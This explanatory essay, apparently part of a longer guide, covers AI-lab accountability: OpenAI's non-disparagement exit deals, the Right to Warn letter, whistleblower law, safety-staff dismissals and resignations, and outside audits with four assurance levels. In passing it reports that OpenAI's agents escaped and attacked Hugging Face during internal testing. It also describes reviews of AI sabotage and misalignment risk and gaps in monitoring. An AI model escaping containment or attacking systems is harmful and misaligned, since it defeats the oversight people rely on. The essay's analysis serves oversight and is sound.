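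Some of these limits are reasonable. A safety researcher may know how to steal a model or how to make it help with a biological weapon, and sharing that knowledge with a newspaper would be dangerous. But a company can call almost anything confidential, and if employees may never go public, the company and the regulator can keep a problem secret.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years OpenAI used contracts to deter former staff from criticising it. On 17 May 2024, days after the leaders of its team for controlling advanced AI resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned.

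The timing mattered because many people who understood OpenAI's safety work were leaving. *OpenAI Exodus*, a roundup from that month, lists seven safety researchers known to have left within six months. Outsiders had taken the silence of former staff as mild reassurance, and now learned that OpenAI had been in a position to buy that silence.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He ended up keeping it, but he didn't know he would when he refused, so his decision is strong evidence that he meant what he said about the company.

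Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman's signature, dated April 2023, was on the papers of the holding company that managed employees' equity. Those papers gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' shares or stop them from selling. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose vested shares. Some departing employees had only seven days to review the exit documents. When one asked for more time, a company representative warned that refusing to sign could affect their equity, as it could for everyone.

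The signature doesn't prove that Altman lied, because chief executives sign long legal documents they haven't read, and lawyers often copy harsh terms from one contract to the next. But somebody designed a system in which the penalty for criticising the company was losing one's savings, and staff enforced it by email. Altman's best defence was that he hadn't noticed. Kwon said his team had spotted the problem about a month before the story came out. If so, OpenAI's managers knew about it and still hadn't told the people bound by the terms.

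Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising not to cancel any vested shares and releasing them from their non-disparagement agreements unless those agreements were mutual. The company had kept these terms for years while only insiders knew about them.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment contracts made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's permission before disclosing certain information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms. The SEC has fined other companies, including private ones, for similar clauses, but it has not announced any action against OpenAI. The dispute partly led to Chuck Grassley's bill. His office's announcement,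 *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cites the chilling effect of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the reason for the bill.

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that his company, too, had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and that some agreements had been unclear about whether the person could mention those terms. He said that Anthropic had begun removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. The removal began only after the scandal at OpenAI. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic threatened anyone's vested equity, which was the worst part of OpenAI's system.

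### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles, which the table compares with the law as of December 2026.

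| What the letter asked for | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| No contract that bans criticism about risks, and no loss of earned pay for it | Bans contracts that stop covered staff from reporting to officials or managers | A contract can't remove the right to report a breach |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts | An anonymous internal route at large developers; no route to independent experts | Internal channels; anonymous reports to the AI Office |
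| Freedom to raise concerns in public, without revealing trade secrets | No | Only about breaches, and only in some situations |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other routes have failed | No | Yes, if the information concerns a breach |

The last request is the most controversial because it leaves employees to decide whether the other routes have failed, and someone who judges wrongly could publish information that helps a criminal. The letter asks staff to limit this risk by not releasing confidential information unnecessarily. It also accepts that companies with an adequate internal process could require employees to use it first, which gives labs a good reason to build a channel that employees trust.

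### The labs' own policies

OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in March 2024, after the outside review of Altman's dismissal, and published its policy on raising concerns that October. In the summer of 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, began a campaign for the other labs to publish theirs. It found that OpenAI was then the only frontier lab to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI also had the worst record on silencing former staff, and it was probably more open about its rules for current staff because that scandal had left it with more to prove.

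Anthropic put some of its promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy instead. Since October 2024 it has promised that staff can report breaches of that policy anonymously, and that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. The second promise covers speaking in public more clearly than SB 53's requirements do. Google and Meta had company-wide codes of conduct with ways to report misconduct, but a code written for bribery and harassment may give little guidance to someone worried about a model.

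SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but doesn't require them to publish their internal policies. Under the EU's code of practice, one sign of a healthy culture is that a company tells its workers about its whistleblowing policy every year, for example by posting it on its website. An investigator who finds a policy should check whether it covers dangers that break no law as well as misconduct, whether contractors can use it, and who investigates a complaint about the chief executive.

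Employees may be afraid to report problems even when a company's policy is good, so the AI Whistleblower Initiative also asked companies for evidence that their systems work, such as how many reports they receive and what happens to them. If a lab receives no reports, it may have no problems, or its employees may not trust the channel. A lab that receives 40 reports and changes a few decisions in response is more reassuring than one that receives none.

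### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that the alleged violations involved work with an outside evaluator, and that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before.

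ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. They feared that the dismissals had damaged a culture in which staff could disagree openly. OpenAI replied that the decision was a matter of trust and "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

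Outsiders can't settle whether the firings were justified, because neither side has published the messages. OpenAI may have a good case. A lab can't let each researcher decide which secrets to share, and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it fired the employees for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, agreed that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but thought that everything depended on what kind of information was involved (quoted in Chinese in 爱范儿, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). OpenAI could have described the information in general terms, or asked Zico Kolter's Safety and Security Committee to review the case and publish a conclusion.

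The dispute also shows a gap in SB 53. The law protects reports to officials, managers and colleagues with authority to investigate. METR is none of these, so a researcher who tells an evaluator too much may have no protection, even if the company invited the evaluator in. The three could have a stronger claim if they had raised the same concerns with a manager first and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal.

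Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That goes slightly too far, since Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did. But dismissals can make leaks and reports rarer whatever the reason for them. Suppose ten people know about a skipped test and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

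1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If the dismissals halve each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance that at least one of ten people reports falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. If the company also lets only three people see the results, it falls to 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. Silence from OpenAI's staff should therefore reassure outsiders less than it did before October. Outsiders should also watch how many people at each lab can read its full risk reports. Anthropic reduced that number in July 2026.

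### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them well but were locked in a race because they trusted no rival to be as careful. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

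He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the risk that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10% and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. These statements are good confirmation of what people at Anthropic believe. It is also to the company's credit that two senior employees felt able to make them under their own names.

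Coxon's charge of irresponsibility is harder to check. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, although the headline of Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) suggests three years, a figure that includes his time at OpenAI. His warning is therefore mostly an argument about incentives, which outsiders can assess for themselves, and little of it rests on things only he had seen. He would also have had little to report under SB 53, since he alleged no violation and no specific danger.

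His sincerity is easier to judge. Anthropic's shares vest after six months, and he gave up all of his by leaving two months early. If he had wanted both attention and money, he could have waited until November, when the shares would have vested. He kept his equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI just as sharply.

Neither company immediately responded to Huamani's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon was asking people not to rely on general statements of this kind.

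### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson gave up less money, as far as anyone knows, but he had seen much more. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to 爱范儿. On 3 October 2026, he published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had quit.

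According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but thought that a company sprinting "from one launch to the next" couldn't take enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the culture itself was broken.

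Robinson's criticism is more credible because he helped build the system he was criticising and, having written its safety rules, had every reason to believe they worked. Outsiders can confirm his main example, the agents that escaped during testing, because OpenAI has admitted it. But they can't confirm that haste caused the escape without seeing how staff made decisions in June and July.

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It did not address his claim about why things went wrong. That same week, OpenAI shelved an Astra launch because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, which is better evidence in its favor than the reply.

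Robinson's resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's, because nobody outside knows how much money he gave up. After three and a half years much of his equity had probably vested, and since the 2024 reversal he could criticise OpenAI without losing it. Some readers online reasonably demanded that everyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. But being rich doesn't make a resigning employee wrong, and people who no longer need a salary may simply be freer to speak.

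### How much a resignation proves

Even a careful lab with thousands of employees will lose some people who think it is reckless. If one in a thousand employees would leave publicly over safety each year whatever the lab did, outsiders should expect five such departures a year from a lab with 5,000 staff. Outsiders therefore learn less from the number of resignations than from who resigned and what they described. Farewell messages can also be misleading. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba posted amicable goodbyes when they left xAI in early 2026, while Elon Musk made it sound as if he had pushed them out.

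Lawfare goes further and argues that the departures of researchers from OpenAI in 2024 were themselves a warning. Its reasoning is that people who think AI could be deadly, and whose job is to make it safer, give up their best chance to help when they leave, so they would leave only if they had concluded that the company was no longer serious about safety. This is persuasive for the leaders of a safety team who couldn't get computing power, but less so for people who can do similar work elsewhere, and there were many more such jobs by 2026 than in 2024. Some people also leave because they are exhausted or because they were overruled on something they were wrong about.

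Outsiders learn most from a resignation when the person first raised concerns internally and can describe what happened. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI, told executives and the board about his concerns before he left in 2024, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. Outsiders can then ask how the executives responded, because that response is closer to evidence about their intentions than the resignation is.

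### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. There are good reasons to leave. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a lab that loses them may have to slow down. Employees who care about safety also reassure customers and recruits, and help leaders feel that somebody is taking care of the problem. If leaders ignore these employees whenever a release is at stake, they improve the company's reputation and get little in return. They can also speak far more freely outside the company.

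But nearly every mechanism for checking on a lab's leaders depends on informed people inside it. Kolter's committee reviews what OpenAI's safety researchers tell it. SB 53 gives its strongest protections to the staff who manage catastrophic risks, but those protections don't help the public if these staff have left. Anthropic's employees have a vote on some protections for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a workforce without its most safety-minded members would be more likely to help the founders weaken the trust. In the earlier example, if five of the ten people who knew about the skipped test had already resigned, the chance of a report would fall from 65% to 41%. It would fall further if those who resigned were the most willing to speak.

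Employees who leave one at a time also give up their bargaining power for little in return. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. If a few hundred of them threatened to leave over a specific release, that would worry a chief executive more than one resignation a month.

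So Bengio's advice seems right for people whose work mainly makes models more capable, and for those whose managers have already dismissed their warnings. It seems wrong for someone who runs the dangerous-capability tests, reads the incident reports and would really go to the attorney general. But almost everyone who stays believes they are such an exception. They can easily put off the decision because their shares vest every few months and they feel loyal to their colleagues. An employee who stays for safety's sake could list now the events that would make them report or resign, and give the list to a friend outside the company who will ask about it.

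## What outside auditors and evaluators can check

Employees who reveal what is in a lab's records may lose their jobs. An outside auditor can read some of the same records with the lab's permission and tell the public whether they match what its leaders say.

In such an inspection, the auditor picks a public claim specific enough to be proven false, obtains the internal records that would show whether it is, and publishes the result. The company may ask the auditor to leave out genuine secrets, but it must not be able to change or suppress the conclusion. For example, an auditor with OpenAI's monthly records of chip use could have checked in a few days whether the company was giving its team working on how to control advanced AI the computing power it had promised.

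### Auditing a model and auditing a company

Most outside evaluators test models, for instance by checking whether a model can write working code for a cyberattack. The results matter for safety but reveal little about intentions, because careful and reckless leaders can run labs with equally dangerous models. These leaders differ in what they do once they learn the results. To find out how they responded, an auditor needs release checklists, meeting minutes and messages, and has to talk to the people who took part in the decision.

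*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the company as a whole. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor assesses one part of a company correctly but misjudges the danger the company poses. A company may run a riskier model internally than the one it shows the auditor, or loosen a filter soon after the test. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and a company can secure its public service well but leave its model weights poorly protected. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an audit of the products OpenAI was selling at the time would probably have missed the problem.

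### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs are the authors' rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, an organisation chart, written statements from the company, a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
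| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, records of computing use and decisions, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself |
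| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought the second level would be feasible by the middle of that year. They thought the third might be feasible by early 2027 if companies and others soon invested heavily in it.

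At the first two levels, auditors can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. An honest lab and a moderately skilled liar could both pass an audit at the first level. This seriously limits what these audits can show about intentions, because the leaders outsiders most need to identify are the ones most willing to deceive an auditor.

The authors also set rules on independence, which become stricter at higher levels. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company. Audit firms should not depend on one client for much of their revenue or mix auditing with consulting, and people who move between a lab and an auditor should wait before working on that lab's audits. Payment must never depend on the findings, and at the third level it must come from someone other than the company. Some of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they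 might benefit if demand for audits grew. But the authors are frank about what audits can't detect, which makes their proposal more credible.

### An example: can safety staff delay a release?

Suppose a lab's chief executive says that its safety team can delay any release. The table applies the four levels to this claim.

| Level | Records needed | The most an auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
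| 1 | The written release policy, the organisation chart, a signed statement that the team has this power, and the checklist for one model | The rule exists, and the company's documents show that it followed the rule for this model |
| 2 | Checklists, logs of objections and decision records for a sample of releases, plus interviews with safety and product staff | In the sampled releases, safety staff asked for four delays and got three |
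| 3 | Every release decision as it happens, internal messages about safety, and freedom to interview anyone involved | Executives very probably did not overrule the team this year |
| 4 | Logs that nobody can secretly alter, short-notice visits, and a second team that repeats the work | The same, even if executives tried to hide a release |

The auditor should start with the occasions when safety staff asked for a delay. If they never asked for one, nobody has tested whether the company's leaders would agree to it. If they did, the auditor should find out how long the company waited, what it expected to lose by waiting and what reasons the executives gave at the time.

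At the second level, the result depends on how the auditor chooses the sample. Suppose the lab made 30 releases and executives overruled the safety team in three of them. An auditor who examines five releases at random will miss all three cases with a probability of

(25 × 24 × 23) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 57%.

If the auditor examines 15 of the 30 releases, chosen at random, the chance of missing all three falls to (15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 11%. If the company chooses the releases, it can leave out all three.

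### The rules for reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone further than most labs in writing down rules for outside review. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult its board and obtain the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

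Reviewers receive the risk report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it. Anthropic may withhold from them only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It can cut more from the public version, for example to protect trade secrets, people's privacy or public safety, and the reviewers say whether those cuts are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

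These are good terms, but they are rarely compulsory. Anthropic must arrange a full review only if a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and also leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions. Any one of the chief executive, the employee responsible for the policy, the board or the trust can decide that a report leaves out too much. The trust can also demand a review at any time, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it had not done so as of August 2026.

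Anthropic has reached the threshold. It could still avoid a compulsory review by redacting less, but then outsiders could read the evidence themselves.

About once a year, Anthropic must also have a third party check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were wise, so a lab could pass even if it released a dangerous model.

### What the published reviews found

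METR has done most of the reviewing so far. In its first pilot, METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. The following spring, it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

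METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was more critical. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model was already too capable for most of the relevant tests to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

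Five employees at first gave other answers. Anthropic asked them to clarify, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of it. METR also warned that questioning only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, although it saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. It considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of such automation.

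This review is modest evidence in favour of Anthropic's leaders. METR found the mistake in information that Anthropic had given it, and a company set on deceiving its reviewer would have withheld that information. But the mistake made the model look safer, and the public would probably not have learned of it without a reviewer. METR also saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, whereas an auditor at the second level of assurance could have interviewed the five employees.

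METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, long after customers had started using the model. Even an earlier review could not have blocked the release, because Anthropic's chief executive and the employee responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of that review, and it kept that right for a lighter one in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the October review, relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing from either review. It had also let METR tell people that the earlier review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared. Even so, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without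 being asked.

The arrangement became much stronger on paper in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Its other evaluators are SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The most important detail for judging the leaders is whether the METR team can read records of executives' decisions as well as study the models.

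### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other labs

The closest thing to a shared inspection is a pilot that METR ran in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI agents internally. xAI did not participate. METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

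OpenAI has tried several other kinds of outside review. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it asked outside experts to criticize drafts of its risk assessment. It has exchanged safety tests with Anthropic and published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, although most labs keep such contracts secret. After the attack on Hugging Face, it brought in METR, which had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises but returned twice because the first data were not enough. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI responded by expanding that monitoring.

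Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing of its models without naming the testers. Outsiders therefore can't ask those testers how long they had, what Google refused to show them or whether they were free to disagree. Google could easily fix this by publishing the testers' names, since that would reveal no trade secrets.

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer and rarely had more than a few weeks for a test. The researchers knew of no outside assessment of a frontier lab's safety culture. The longer visits that OpenAI and Anthropic have since allowed could begin to change this.

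### Why a reviewer might go easy on a lab

The labs choose most of their own reviewers. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. On the day of the report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to the group that had investigated OpenAI's incident. Anthropic may have had a good reason for this choice, but a company that can turn away any reviewer could turn away the strictest one, and outsiders wouldn't know why.

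Reviewers also have a reason to avoid upsetting labs they hope to review again. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. If a lab ended that access after a harsh report, METR's work would be much less valuable. METR has criticized Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that this worry hasn't silenced it, but outsiders can't see what it may have chosen to leave out.

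Leaders can also keep their most important decisions out of the records. Two executives might agree by telephone to ignore an objection, and the file would contain only the word "approved". An auditor can interview the participants separately and compare their accounts with the timing of the release. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Auditors could treat missing records similarly. If a lab had to keep a signed list of objections and replies for every release, an executive who wanted to hide a dispute would have to falsify the list, which is riskier than leaving the dispute unrecorded.

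### Enron's auditor

Financial auditors have dealt with these problems for much longer. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after using partnerships to hide its debts. Its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Objecting to the accounts would have put all $52 million at risk, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen also had to audit arrangements it had helped to design.

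Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which limited the consulting auditors may do for clients and created a board to inspect auditors. The reforms helped, but accounting firms still depend on their clients, and inspectors still find auditors who follow a checklist and miss the larger problem. Financial audits also have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, though many investors believe a clean audit rules it out.

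METR is more independent than Andersen was in that it takes no fee for its assessments. Accenture is also an evaluator, but its main business is consulting, so an investigator should find out what other work it does with Anthropic and how much that work is worth.

In most other respects, AI auditing is weaker than financial auditing. Listed companies must have their accounts audited by firms that follow detailed standards and can lose their licences. AI evaluators have few agreed standards, and nobody can take away their right to practise. Financial auditors can also ask a bank to confirm a company's cash balance, but nobody outside a lab can confirm what its executives said in a meeting. Claims about computing power are an exception when a lab rents its chips, because another company bills it for them.

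### Making auditors harder to influence

One remedy is to pay auditors from a common fund. Labs could pay a levy into it, or insurers or a regulator could hire the auditors. Insurers would have a financial reason to want an accurate answer. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work. Money should not be the obstacle, since auditing all five labs at $1 million each would cost $5 million, or about 0.01% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in 2026. Pooled funding would do little for METR, which already refuses payment but depends on the labs for access.

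Rotating reviewers would reduce that dependence. American rules already require the partner who leads a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. Reviewers who know they will soon be replaced, whatever they write, have less reason to please the company. But perhaps only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI, and a new team may need months to understand a lab. Replacing the lead reviewer every few years while keeping some of the specialists would be a sensible compromise.

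Only a legal mandate can stop a lab from refusing an audit altogether. The EU's code of practice comes closest to one. It calls on signatories to obtain independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, and the European Commission can also examine models itself. California's SB 53 does not require an audit. A mandate could backfire if labs could choose the least demanding auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want a public body to accredit auditors, inspect their work and expel the careless ones.

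Such a body would also need oversight, since a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that this worry is not just theoretical. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint the body's directors. The body should also publish its rules. Semafor reports that in September 2026 groups from the left and the right asked the Trump administration to release an AI security framework it had kept private.

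Leaders who want outsiders to believe them could sign a contract without waiting for a law to require it. The contract could guarantee a reviewer access to decision records for three years, give the company no veto over publication, and make it pay a large sum to charity if it ends the arrangement early. Leaders who expected to break their own safety rules would have good reason to refuse those terms, so signing would be much better evidence of sincerity than a speech in favour of independent audits.
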